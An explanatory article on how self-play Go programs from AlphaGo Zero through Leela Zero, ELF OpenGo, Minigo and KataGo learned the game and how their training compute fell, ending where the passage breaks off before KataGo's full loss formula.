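# The falling compute cost of superhuman Go, from AlphaGo Zero to Leela Zero and KataGo

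## How a program learns Go by playing itself, and what the first systems used

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, described AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a paper in *Nature*. Given only the rules, the program started with random moves and reached superhuman strength by playing millions of games against itself, a method called self-play. Few others could afford the hardware, but volunteers and companies built their own versions. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, presented KataGo, which surpassed one of the best of these versions with about one fiftieth of the computation. The number of games fell by much less, because of how such a program learns.

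### The game

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 crossings of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling the last empty crossing next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Each player then scores one point for every crossing they occupy or surround, and White gets extra points, called komi, for moving second. Komi is typically 7.5 points, and the half point rules out a draw. If the players divide the whole board between them, Black needs at least 185 points to win, and the margin of victory doesn't matter.

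Chess programs were beating champions in the 1990s with evaluation rules that experts wrote by hand. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, recounts that nobody found rules that worked for Go, so programs had to learn the game from data. DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo programs learned first from human games and then from self-play. Two of them became benchmarks for later programs. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016, and AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

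### The network and the search

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network with two outputs. Its input is a stack of 19×19 grids that mark where each side's stones stood in the last eight positions, plus one grid for whose turn it is. The network passes this input through a series of residual blocks, each of which applies small filters across the board and adds the result to its input. The first version had 20 blocks with 256 channels (parallel filters), written b20×c256. One output, the policy, gives a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points and the pass). The other, the value, is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win.

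The program could simply play the move with the highest policy probability. Instead it first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations, normally one position at a time. Each such step is a playout (DeepMind's papers call it a simulation). A playout starts at the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every position the move *a* with the highest score:

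score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a. P(a) is the policy's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of earlier playouts through it, and N is the sum of N(a) over all moves at that position. The constant c controls how much the search explores. When a playout reaches a position that isn't in the tree, the program adds the position, runs the network on it once, and uses the resulting value to update the averages and counts along the path.

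The second term is a bonus that favors moves with few playouts relative to their policy probability. With c = 1.1, the setting Wu reports for KataGo, and 100 playouts from a position, a move with a policy probability of 50% and 60 playouts gets a bonus of 0.090. A move with a probability of 5% and five playouts gets 0.092. The next playout therefore goes to the less likely move, provided its average value is about as good. If the result is bad, that move's Q falls and the search turns to other moves.

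All of this depends on the rules of Go, which serve as a perfect simulator. With them, a program can determine the exact position after any move and the exact score of any finished game using almost no computation.

The benefit of search can be measured on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength. If two players have ratings A and B, the first wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. Games between versions of one program produce unrealistically high ratings, so Silver and colleagues tied their scale to the matches that earlier AlphaGo programs had played against human professionals. On that scale, the fully trained AlphaGo Zero network was rated 3,055 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, without search, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds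 per move.

In a comparison on a fixed set of self-play games, replacing the older convolutional design with residual blocks raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points, and combining the separate policy and value networks into one added about another 600.

### One turn of the training loop

That gap between the bare network and the network with search is what drives the training. The search produces better moves than the policy proposes, so its choices can serve as a teacher for the policy. AlphaGo Zero's loop started with random weights and ran like this:

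1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 playouts before each move. For the first 30 moves it picks moves at random in proportion to their playouts, which keeps the games varied, and afterwards it takes the move with the most playouts. Random noise in the policy at the root of the tree lets the search try moves that the network would otherwise ignore.
2. At every move the program records a training sample: the position, and the share of playouts that went to each move. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program writes +1 or −1 into all the samples from that game, depending on whether the player to move went on to win.
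3. Meanwhile the training process draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights. It pushes the policy towards the search's distribution of playouts and the value towards the actual winner.
4. After every 1,000 such adjustments the new network plays 400 games against the current best. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over and plays the next games.

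In symbols, step 3 reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is the game's result, v the predicted value, π the search's distribution over moves and p the policy. The last term, with its own small constant c, keeps the weights θ from growing large, which discourages the network from memorising its data.

At the start of training, the policy is close to random and the value estimates are meaningless, so only the results of finished games are reliable. The network learns from these results which late positions tend to win, the search begins to favour moves that lead to them, and the policy starts to imitate the search. The improved network makes the search stronger, which provides a better training target for the next round. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence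 and keeping groups alive. It learned to handle ladders surprisingly late, although these long capturing sequences, which can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn in Go.

To save computation, the program also resigned games that looked clearly lost. It played one game in ten to the end regardless, so that the designers could check that it was resigning fewer than 5% of the games it could have won.

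### Many lessons about moves, one about the result

Each game provides much more training data for the policy than for the value. In a 200-move game, the policy gets 200 separate targets, each a distribution over the legal moves based on 1,600 playouts. The value gets a single win or loss, copied onto all 200 positions. Wu describes this as "only one noisy binary result per entire game".

The result is noisy because it depends on everything that happens later. Black may play well for 150 moves, misjudge one corner near the end and lose by half a point. Every position with Black to move is then labeled −1, including those in which Black was clearly ahead. The label doesn't show when Black lost the lead or that the game was close. These errors average out only over many games.

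A network trained on many positions from few games can easily memorise the results instead of learning to judge positions. This happened when DeepMind trained an earlier AlphaGo network to predict winners from human games. Its squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on games it had not seen. In a later experiment on human games, Silver and colleagues cut the weight of the value error to one hundredth to prevent this. In self-play they could weight the value and move-prediction errors equally, because the program could always produce more games.

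Nearly all the computation in self-play learning goes into playing the games. At 200 moves a game and 1,600 playouts a move, one game takes about 320,000 network evaluations. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero's shorter run of 4.9 million games would have needed about 1.6 trillion evaluations to produce its data, while training drew only about 1.4 billion positions from that data.

### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

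The shorter run lasted about three days and used the 20-block network. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, whereas AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, the two played 100 games under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours of thinking time each, and AlphaGo Zero won all 100.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of human professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player beat it within the first day of training.

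The longer run again started from random play, using a 40-block network, and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The finished program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Their ratings from much faster games, 5,185 and 4,858, predict a score of about 87%, close to the actual 89%. Neither run included a match against a person. The evidence that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman is that it beat programs that had themselves beaten the best professionals. With margins this large, that is hard to dispute for ordinary games.

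AlphaGo Zero trained on far more hardware than it used in matches, which it played on a single machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks. The exact amount is unclear because the *Nature* paper lists 64 graphics processors for adjusting the weights but doesn't give the number of machines that played the training games. In *AlphaZero Results*, a set of lecture slides, McAllester (2020) used the 0.4 seconds that each move took to estimate that the games required about eight years of search time in three days, or roughly 1,000 searches running at once. That estimate implies games of only about 130 moves; at 200 moves, it would be about 12 years and 1,500 searches.

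### AlphaZero, and its two sets of figures

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used one algorithm and one network design for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. A Go position stays equivalent when the board is rotated or mirrored, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to turn every position into eight training positions. Because AlphaZero used the same algorithm for all three games, it did not do this. It used 800 playouts a move and dropped the 400-game test, so the newest network always played the next games.

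Two papers report different figures for AlphaZero's Go training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), a preprint, gives 34 hours and 21 million games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the version published in *Science*, gives 13 days. In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, Yamashita (2019) compared the two papers' supplementary tables, where the later paper lists 140 million games. The chess and shogi entries had not changed, and he asked whether the new Go figures were a typo.

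DeepMind probably trained AlphaZero on Go twice, publishing the first run in the preprint and the second in *Science*. Both runs lasted 700,000 training steps, but the first took 34 hours and the second took 13 days. The figures within each paper are consistent. In the preprint, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee at step 165,000, after 8 hours, which matches a steady pace over 34 hours. In *Science*, it did so at step 74,000, after 30 hours, and a steady pace over 13 days would have taken about 33. Both runs used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play games, and their rates of play were similar, at roughly 620,000 games an hour in the first and 450,000 in the second. The number of second-generation TPUs used for training fell from 64 to 16.

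| | AlphaGo Zero, short run | AlphaGo Zero, long run | AlphaZero, 2017 preprint | AlphaZero, 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million | 21 million | 140 million (from Yamashita) |
| Playouts per move | 1,600 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Positions drawn in training, per game played (calculated) | about 290 | about 220 | about 140 | about 20 |
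| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero, short run | 61% against AlphaGo Zero, short run |

The second-to-last row matters for any claim about how many games a program "needs", because that number depends on how much training the designers choose to do on each game. The later AlphaZero run passed AlphaGo Lee in fewer than half as many training steps as the earlier run, but assuming a steady rate of play, it had generated about 13 million games by then, compared with about 5 million in the earlier run.

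AlphaZero played both matches against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. A score of 60% or 61% is a lead of only 70 to 80 Elo points, and neither paper reports a match against the 40-day version. Silver and colleagues conclude that a general method can match one that used the board's symmetries to multiply its data by eight.

Wu estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run used about 41 TPU-years, a TPU-year being one TPU running for one year. That corresponds to 5,000 TPUs running for three days, but the preprint gives 34 hours, which would be about 19 TPU-years on the same number of chips, and the *Science* paper gives 13 days, which would be about 178. The figure of 41 is therefore best read as an order of magnitude. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the *Science* paper (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), compares the speed at which a first-generation TPU runs a trained network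 to that of an Nvidia Titan V, a graphics card on general sale.

These numbers came to represent how much data deep learning needs, because even the smallest of them, 4.9 million games, would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. The thousands of chips used to generate the games also suggested that deep learning needs a lot of hardware, and it was easy to confuse the two needs.

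## Reproducing AlphaGo Zero: Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Minigo

DeepMind published papers about AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero but did not release its code or trained networks, so anyone who wanted such a program had to train their own. A successful reproduction shows that the method works outside DeepMind. A faithful one also shows how much compute the method takes as DeepMind described it, including any compute the original wasted.

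### Pascutto's estimate of 1,700 years

The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto had already written the chess program Sjeng and the Go program Leela. On 20 October 2017, a day after the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, he sent a computer Go mailing list a message titled *Zero performance* (Pascutto, 2017), in which he worked out how long it would take him to repeat DeepMind's longer run.

He had rebuilt the 40-block network and timed it on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end gaming card. The card evaluated eight positions at a time and got through 2,000 such batches in 93 seconds, or about 170 positions a second. A move with 1,600 playouts would therefore take 9.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for DeepMind. The rest is multiplication:

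29 million games × 200 moves × 9.3 seconds ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years

He guessed 200 moves per game because he couldn't find the average length, and a shorter average would lower the total in proportion. He also assumed that every playout needs one network evaluation, and that every game, including the nearly random ones at the start, uses the full network and the full search. He counted no time for training, which was a safe simplification. His card could do the 1,000 training steps between two versions of the network in about four and a half hours, whereas the 400-game test of the new version would take eight and a half days. At the same speed, the card would have needed less than two years for all the training in DeepMind's 40-day run.

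Pascutto had first guessed seven years, assuming that the 64 graphics processors in the paper had done all the work: 64 processors running for 40 days is about seven processor-years. His new figure was about 240 times higher, and he asked the list to tell him that he had "missed a factor of 100 or more somewhere". Nobody found a mistake, but one reader pointed to an online comment that DeepMind had used thousands of TPUs, which would explain the gap.

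Other replies suggested ways to reduce the computation. Álvaro Begué proposed a network with 20 blocks and 128 channels, which needs about an eighth of the computation because it has half as many layers, each with a quarter of the arithmetic. Pascutto thought 400 playouts a move might be enough, which saves another factor of four. Together these changes would cut the 1,700 years to about 53. He also noted that a project could start small without losing anything if it kept all its game records, because it could later train a bigger network on them. He expected ten people to help, or 80 with a lot of luck, so he still estimated that the full-scale work would take 20 to 170 years.

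### Leela Zero

Five days later Pascutto released the code of Leela Zero, and from 10 November volunteers could contribute computing power to it. The readme describes the program as a "fairly faithful reimplementation" of AlphaGo Zero and includes a warning that the code comes without a trained network.

Leela Zero's volunteers ran a program called autogtp in the background, which generated self-play games with the project's best network and uploaded them to a central server. The project trained new networks on the latest 500,000 games and promoted those that passed AlphaGo Zero's test, a 55% win rate against the current best network. The training games also kept DeepMind's compute-heavy search, with 1,600 playouts a move according to Yakago in the forum discussion *Leela Zero Stuck*.

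Pascutto corrected one flaw in the original design. The input to AlphaGo Zero's network includes a grid that marks whose turn it is, with all ones for Black and all zeros for White. The network's filters treat everything beyond the board as zeros, so the grid also shows where the board ends, but only when Black is to move. Leela Zero adds a second grid, with ones for White. Otherwise the program was given only the rules. A contributor explained in an early forum thread, *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released*, that the scoring counted every stone left on the board, so the network had to learn to capture dead stones before the game ended.

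The number of volunteers surprised Pascutto. In the European Go Federation's interview *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (2018), he said there were generally over 500. Xinhua's *One man's Go program looks to remake AlphaGo Zero* (2018) gives about 500 people a day, with at least 200 connected at any time. Pascutto told Xinhua that his project was still "probably several hundred times slower" than DeepMind's, which had used about 5,000 chips for AlphaZero, each equivalent to about four high-end graphics cards. Such conversions between TPUs and graphics cards were rough. In 2017 he had treated a TPU as equivalent to about one graphics card, while Leela Chess Zero (2018), a sister project for chess, equated it with ten GTX 1080 Ti cards.

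The project made up for some of this by starting small. Its first network had a single block with eight channels, and the project moved to a larger size when the current one stopped improving. By the spring of 2018 it had reached 15 blocks with 192 channels. A larger network evaluates fewer positions in the same time, so it isn't always a better player. That June, a 20-block candidate won about 57% of its games against a 15-block network at equal playouts. According to *Leela Zero progress thread*, a long-running forum discussion, Pascutto judged it no stronger than the current 15-block network, and at equal thinking time it was weaker. The project switched to 20 blocks later that year and eventually to 40 blocks with 256 channels, the size of DeepMind's largest network.

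After Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a much stronger program, Leela Zero began training on games that ELF's network had played against itself, as well as its own. By June 2018 the training data included more than 200,000 ELF games, which Pascutto capped at 250,000, or half the training window. According to *Leela Zero progress thread*, someone later trained a 40-block network on a mixture of ELF and Leela Zero games. It matched the newest version of ELF, and the project used its games to speed up the training of the 20-block networks.

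Leela Zero's later strength came partly from Facebook's 2,000 processors, so only its early results are a clean test of what volunteers could achieve from scratch. In the first days of April 2018, before it began borrowing from Facebook's ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero was already beating Chinese professionals online, including national champions, though Xinhua reported that it made some very amateurish mistakes.

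Leela Zero relied on volunteers, and people sometimes uploaded wrong data. SAI, a later project built on Leela Zero, therefore requires its volunteers to register. Leela Chess Zero's developers found bugs in its code and threw out the games that the bugs had contaminated.

One computer was enough to train a strong network on a smaller board. Pascutto (2018), in *Leela Zero on 9x9*, reported that a single user with one graphics card had played 3.2 million games on a 9×9 board in three months, or about two and a half seconds a game, and that the resulting network led the rankings on a public server for Go programs. Pascutto estimated 31 minutes a game for the full board.

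The main run ended slowly. In a December 2019 notice, reposted on a Go forum in *End of Leela Zero Development January 31 2020?* (Sigaty, 2019), Pascutto wrote that the project had played 500,000 games without promoting a network. The training window was therefore full of games by the same network. He enlarged the window, lowered the learning rate one last time and planned to shut the server at the end of January. He had no time to organise a second run. Three new networks appeared within days and the server stayed on, but people were leaving. In July 2020, *Leela Zero has less and less people helping to train* (tchan001, 2020) reported fewer than 50 connected machines. The server closed on 15 February 2021, by which time KataGo had overtaken Leela Zero's strongest networks.

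The project doesn't seem to have published a final count of games or contributors. Dave Sigaty gave the closest available figures in a reply to tchan001: the first 20 million games had taken about two and a half years, and volunteers were then adding 2,500 to 3,500 a day. If that rate held until the server closed, the total was about 21 million games, fewer than the 29 million of AlphaGo Zero's longer run. The total number of contributors is unknown, since the figures of 200 to 500 count only people connected at a given time or on a given day.

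### ELF OpenGo

Facebook's researchers used hardware closer to DeepMind's. The first network they trained, in April 2018, won all 20 of its games against top professionals. However, they had changed the code during training, so even they could not repeat the run. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes a second run, which they started from random play and documented in full.

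ELF OpenGo's network had 20 blocks and 256 channels. The training run took around 16 days, with 2,000 V100 GPUs playing games and eight training the network. They played about 20 million games at 1,600 playouts a move, and the network was trained for 1.5 million steps of 2,048 positions each.

The introduction of the same paper gives a different figure, nine days on 2,000 GPUs. Tian and colleagues don't explain the difference, but nine days is probably the time taken to reach superhuman strength, and 16 days the time for the complete run. At a steady pace, training would have reached about step 840,000 on the ninth day. The network matched the April version, which had beaten the professionals, after roughly a million steps, or about 11 days. It could well have been better than any human somewhat earlier.

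The 20 million games come from the full 16-day run. Each GPU played about one move a second, so 2,000 of them would have played 2.8 billion moves in 16 days. That is about 140 moves a game, which is plausible if many games end in resignation. Over nine days, the average would be fewer than 80 moves a game. The full run used about 88 GPU-years, and the first nine days used about 49. The network that Facebook released comes from step 1.29 million, near day 14, by which point the run had used about 75 GPU-years. Any comparison with ELF depends on which of these figures it uses.

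Before they could start, the researchers had to fill gaps in DeepMind's descriptions:

| Setting | In DeepMind's papers, according to Tian and colleagues | Choice for ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration constant c in the search formula | Not given | 1.5 |
| Virtual loss: a temporary penalty that keeps parallel playouts from all following the same path | Not given | 1.0 |
| Number of recent games that training draws from | 500,000 for AlphaGo Zero, not given for AlphaZero | 500,000 |
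| Policy target after move 30, when the program always plays its top move | Unclear whether the target is that one move or still the distribution of playouts | Distribution of playouts for every move |
| Hardware for playing games | Not given for AlphaGo Zero, 5,000 TPUs for AlphaZero | 2,000 V100s |

Some of these settings make a large difference. With a virtual loss of 0.1, the network won only 22% of its games against the same network with the default of 1.0, and with 5.0 it won 30%. The researchers also compared three values of the exploration constant in shortened training runs, and 1.5 was clearly the best. DeepMind presumably ran similar experiments, but the number of games in a final run doesn't include them.

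Other problems came up only during training. Early on, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned games it could still have won and the games became less varied. The researchers fixed this by training on equal numbers of Black and White wins. In another case, they accidentally gave the policy's error 1/362 of its proper weight. The program reached the level of a good amateur and then barely improved, which suggests that search needs a good policy as well as a good value estimate.

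The largest saving came from letting machines continue their unfinished games when a new network arrived. Each GPU played many games at once, so a single game took about an hour, while a new network arrived every 10 to 15 minutes. The first version of the system, modelled on AlphaGo Zero, discarded unfinished games whenever it loaded a new network. The second, modelled on AlphaZero, continued them with the new network, so one network might play the opening and a later one the endgame. This produced more than five times as many games on the same hardware. When the researchers trained two small networks for 12 hours, one under each system, the one from the second system won all 100 games between them.

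ELF's speed can also be used to check Pascutto's estimate. A V100 played one move a second with 20 blocks. With 40 blocks it would have needed about two seconds a move, so 29 million games of 200 moves would have taken it about 370 years. Pascutto's figure of 1,700 years was therefore sound for a 2017 gaming card that evaluated eight positions at a time. The difference comes from ELF's faster card, lower numerical precision and evaluation of up to 128 positions together, not from any change in what the program learned from each game.

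In February 2019, Facebook AI (2019) released the code, the 20 million games and 1,500 intermediate networks. It acknowledged that most researchers still couldn't repeat the run because they didn't have the computing resources, and it released the games to help with this.

### Minigo

*Minigo* (2019), a workshop paper about reproducing research, describes a version of AlphaZero built on Google's public cloud. The developers report that after ten days of training from scratch on 800 Cloud TPUs, the program could "play evenly against LeelaZero and ELF OpenGo". This is weaker evidence than ELF's games against professionals because it depends on the strength of the other two programs, but DeepMind offered the same kind of evidence for AlphaGo Zero.

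Minigo's run of ten days on 800 TPUs used about 22 TPU-years. Tian and colleagues estimate that one of their V100s generated games about half as fast as one of AlphaGo Zero's TPUs, which would make Minigo's run equivalent to 44 GPU-years. They also cite an image-recognition benchmark in which one TPU matched eight V100s, which would make it 175 GPU-years. ELF's 88 GPU-years lies between these two figures, so there is no good reason to say that either run used less compute. Minigo did widen access, because anyone who could pay could rent the hardware it used.

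### Why the copies stayed expensive

By 2019, three groups outside DeepMind had built very strong Go programs from its published method, using gaming cards, data-centre GPUs and rented TPUs, so the method didn't depend on an unpublished trick or on DeepMind's own machines. The groups weren't entirely independent. Pascutto told the European Go Federation that Facebook's effort had followed his "rather closely", and Leela Zero later trained on ELF's games. No one could test whether the copies were as good as the original, because DeepMind's program wasn't available to play against. Tian and colleagues call their ELF network only "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block versions.

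The computation required stayed high because it is the product of four numbers: the games in a run, the moves in a game, the playouts for each move, and the computation for each playout. For ELF, 20 million games with 140 moves each and 1,600 playouts per move required about 4.5 trillion network evaluations. Facebook's engineers reduced the computation for each evaluation and wasted fewer unfinished games, and Leela Zero saved computation by using small networks at first. But ELF kept AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 playouts per move, although 800 had been enough for AlphaZero.

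The projects also couldn't just play fewer games and train more on each one. ELF OpenGo played about 13 games for every training step, and Tian and colleagues found that a ratio well below ten made training worse, probably because the network memorised its data. AlphaGo Zero had used a ratio of about seven, so the limit may depend on other details of the system.

A program could learn more from each game if it also predicted the final score, or if it were given information about the position that a network takes a long time to work out. Pascutto ruled out human knowledge in Leela Zero, partly because he wanted to see where a self-taught program would agree with the best human players. In June 2018 a forum user proposed retraining from scratch with a method that would handle ladders and count the score accurately. Another user replied that such ideas were "beyond the scope of the Leela Zero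 project".

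## How KataGo changed the training method

David Wu had no such restriction. In a February 2019 blog post for his employer, the trading firm Jane Street, he wrote that he had begun experimenting with Go networks as a private project. He soon had a list of ideas that he could test properly only by doing his own self-play runs, and the firm helped him do those runs.

Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo plays against itself, trains on the games and tests each new network. Wu changed how the program uses its playouts, how information travels through the network and what the network is trained to predict. Wu separates general methods, which use no knowledge of Go beyond its rules and might work in other games, from game-specific ones, such as predicting territory.

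### Full searches on a quarter of the moves

AlphaZero searches every move with the same number of playouts, but the policy and the value need different amounts of search. The value learns from game results, and each game has only one, so it benefits from many quick games even if the moves are a little worse. For the first AlphaGo, DeepMind trained a decent value network on games that the policy played without any search.

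Training the policy requires longer searches, because a short search mostly reproduces the move probabilities the policy already gives, which leaves little to learn. Informal tests that Henrik Forsten posted to the Leela Zero project suggested that policy learning in Go works best with close to AlphaZero's 800 playouts. But with that many playouts on every move, each game result takes a lot of compute.

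Wu's solution is playout cap randomization. KataGo runs a full search on a randomly chosen quarter of the moves, stopping when the tree has 600 nodes, and a fast search of 100 nodes on the rest. It records only the positions with a full search as training samples. It also turns off the random noise at the root in fast searches, because they are used only to choose good moves. After two days of training, Wu began raising the two limits towards 1,000 and 200.

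Suppose a game lasts 200 moves and each node costs one network evaluation. With 600 nodes for every move, the game costs 120,000 evaluations. With Wu's first settings, it has 50 full searches, which cost 30,000 evaluations, and 150 fast ones, which cost 15,000, so the total is 45,000. For the price of three ordinary games, the program can play eight:

| For 360,000 evaluations | 600 nodes on every move | A quarter at 600, the rest at 100 |
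|---|---|---|
| Finished games, each with one result | 3 | 8 |
| Move targets from a full search | 600 | 400 |
| Recorded positions that share one result | 200 | 50 |

The mixed scheme gives the policy a third fewer targets but the value more than twice as many results. Sharing each result among fewer positions (last row) also reduces the risk that the network memorises it. When Wu used 600 nodes for every move, the network overfitted badly, and he had to double the number of recent samples that training drew from. The mixed scheme learned faster than any of the five fixed limits he tried, which ranged from 100 to 600 nodes.

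The method may depend on Go's long games, although it uses no facts about Go. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tried a similar scheme for a chess program, with 600 playouts on a quarter of the moves and 150 on the rest. The 150-playout searches took about 43% of the search work, but their positions didn't become main training samples. Chess games are shorter, their results are often clearer, and the program was already learning to predict those results, so Braun saw no sign that the extra games made up for the lost move targets. He went back to searching every recorded move equally. He doesn't report a separate strength comparison, so the scheme might still help somewhat in chess.

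### Forced playouts and policy target pruning

Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo adds random noise at the root of the search tree to make the search try unlikely moves. A move's probability there is three quarters policy and one quarter noise. Wu noticed that this can fail even when the noise favours a good move. If the move looks bad after one playout, perhaps because its benefit appears only several moves later, the search may never return to it.

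KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of playouts to every move at the root that has already received one:

n_forced(c) = (k · P(c) · ΣN)^(1/2), with k = 2

P(c) is the probability of move c after adding the noise, and ΣN is the number of playouts from the root so far. Whenever a move has fewer than n_forced playouts, the search chooses it next, whatever its score.

A move with a policy probability of only 0.1% and a noise value of 7.7% has a combined probability of 0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 7.7% = 2%. After 100 playouts from the root, its minimum number of playouts is √(2 × 0.02 × 100) = 2. The minimum is 4 after 400 playouts and 6 after 900, so the share of the search that must go to this move, even if it is bad, falls from 2% to 1% and then to 0.67%.

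Suppose that, 400 playouts into the search, the favourite move has a policy probability of 50%, 300 playouts and an average value of 0.10. With KataGo's constant of 1.1, the search formula gives it a score of 0.10 + 0.037 = 0.137. The unlikely move has had one playout, which returned −0.20, so its score is −0.20 + 0.22 = 0.02. If the averages stayed the same, an ordinary search would not try it again until close to 900 playouts, and a 600-node search would end before then. KataGo forces three more playouts of the move. If they find a strong continuation and raise its average to 0.15, its score becomes 0.15 + 0.088 = 0.238, and the ordinary formula now selects it.

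The unlikely move is usually bad, but AlphaZero's policy, which learns to imitate the playouts, would give it a probability of 4/400, or 1%. KataGo removes such playouts from the target after the search, a step that Wu calls policy target pruning. The program takes the move with the most playouts as a benchmark. It subtracts up to n_forced playouts from every other move, as long as that move's score stays below the benchmark's. It then deletes any move that has only one playout left.

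If the unlikely move still averages −0.20 after four playouts, the program can remove three of them, because the move's score with one playout is 0.02, below the favourite's 0.137. Removing the fourth would raise the score to 0.24, above the favourite's, so the subtraction stops at one playout. The deletion rule then removes that last playout, and the move disappears from the target. A move that turned out well keeps its playouts, because removing them would raise its score above the favourite's.

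Pruning also lets a designer change how the search explores without changing what the policy learns. In AlphaZero, changing one also changes the other, because the policy learns from the distribution of playouts. When all moves have the same value, the standard formula spreads playouts roughly in proportion to the policy, so training on them barely changes the policy. Wu's informal tests suggested that search formulas without this property could disrupt training even when they made the program stronger in matches.

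### Global pooling

As a post in the forum thread *Large board go (21x21 and up)* explains, almost all layers of a Go network transform the board only locally. KataGo's network starts with a 5×5 filter, which reaches two points in each direction. Each residual block then has two 3×3 filters, which together extend the reach by two points. In the smallest network, with six blocks, information can travel 14 points, but opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart. In a 20-block network it could in principle travel 42 points, though only by passing through many layers.

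Go has tactics that link distant parts of the board. In a ko, the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the rules forbid retaking immediately. The player who wants to retake usually makes a threat somewhere else first. If the opponent answers it, the position has changed and the player may retake. A ko in the upper right can therefore make an otherwise pointless threat in the lower left the best move.

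Wu added global pooling layers, which summarise the whole board and send the summary back to every point. In the 20-block network, three of the blocks have such a layer, each working on 64 of the 256 channels. For each of these channels, the layer calculates the mean over the board, that mean scaled by the board's width, and the maximum. A small fully connected layer then converts these numbers into one adjustment for each of the other channels and adds it at every point.

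For example, one channel could hold a 1 at a ko and a 0 everywhere else. On the full board, its mean would be only 1/361, but its maximum would be 1 no matter where the ko was. The network could use this maximum to strengthen a channel that marks possible ko threats, so that the policy would prefer them anywhere on the board. The mean is more useful for quantities that add up, such as the difference in territory. KataGo also needs a scaled version of the mean because it trains one network on boards from 9×9 to 19×19, and a lead of a tenth of the board is about eight points on the smallest board and 36 on the largest.

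Wu expects whole-board information to help in games without ko as well, since strong players in many games play simply when ahead and seek complications when behind. Image-recognition researchers had already published a related design called Squeeze-and-Excitation, and Wu mentions similar designs in Leela Chess Zero and Minigo. In chess, Braun found that global pooling seemed to speed up learning but made no clear difference to final strength, though the data from that comparison no longer exist.

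### Predicting the opponent's reply

KataGo's policy output has a second channel, which predicts the opponent's next move. It is trained to match the distribution that the search produces on the following turn, and its error counts 0.15 times as much as the main policy error.

If Black's move threatens to capture a group in the corner, White will probably defend there. To predict that defence, the network has to represent the threat, which also helps it judge Black's move. Predicting the reply also makes it harder for the network to fit the main targets by memorising accidental details of the games.

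KataGo never uses this prediction to choose moves, and the extra output channel adds almost no computation. The idea comes from Darkforest, an earlier Facebook program, whose developers used it to predict moves in human games. As far as Wu knew, KataGo was the first program to use it in AlphaZero-style training. He suggests that a system acting alone could predict its own future actions or what its environment will do next.

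### Predicting territory and score

AlphaGo Zero's training used only the winner from each game's final result, whereas KataGo also learns to predict the final score difference and who will own each point.

Black can lose a game by misjudging one corner. For example, Black might expect to finish with 195 points to White's 166, a win by 21.5 after the 7.5-point komi. If White then captures a group in the corner and 12 points change hands, Black finishes with 183 points to 178 and loses by 2.5 after komi.

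Suppose a network loses a game after misjudging who would own 12 points in a corner. From the game's result alone, training may lower AlphaGo Zero's evaluation of the corner, but it may equally lower its evaluation of the centre or the opposite side, and it takes many more games to establish which correction was right. KataGo's ownership target identifies the points that the network predicted wrongly. If the network had given the expected owner of every point a probability of 95%, each of the 349 correct predictions adds −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to the ownership error, while each of the 12 wrong ones adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The strongest corrections therefore apply to the features that the network used to evaluate the corner.

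The network predicts the score by giving a probability to every possible margin, and two error terms compare these probabilities with the actual result. The first term is smaller when the actual margin was given a higher probability. The second compares cumulative probabilities, so it also depends on how far off the prediction was. Suppose Black wins by 3.5 points, and one network put nearly all the probability on 5.5 while another put it on 25.5. The first term can be equally large for both networks, but the second is about 11 times as large for the network that predicted 25.5, because its prediction was off by 22 points rather than two.

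Leaving out a few small technical terms, the full training loss is then:

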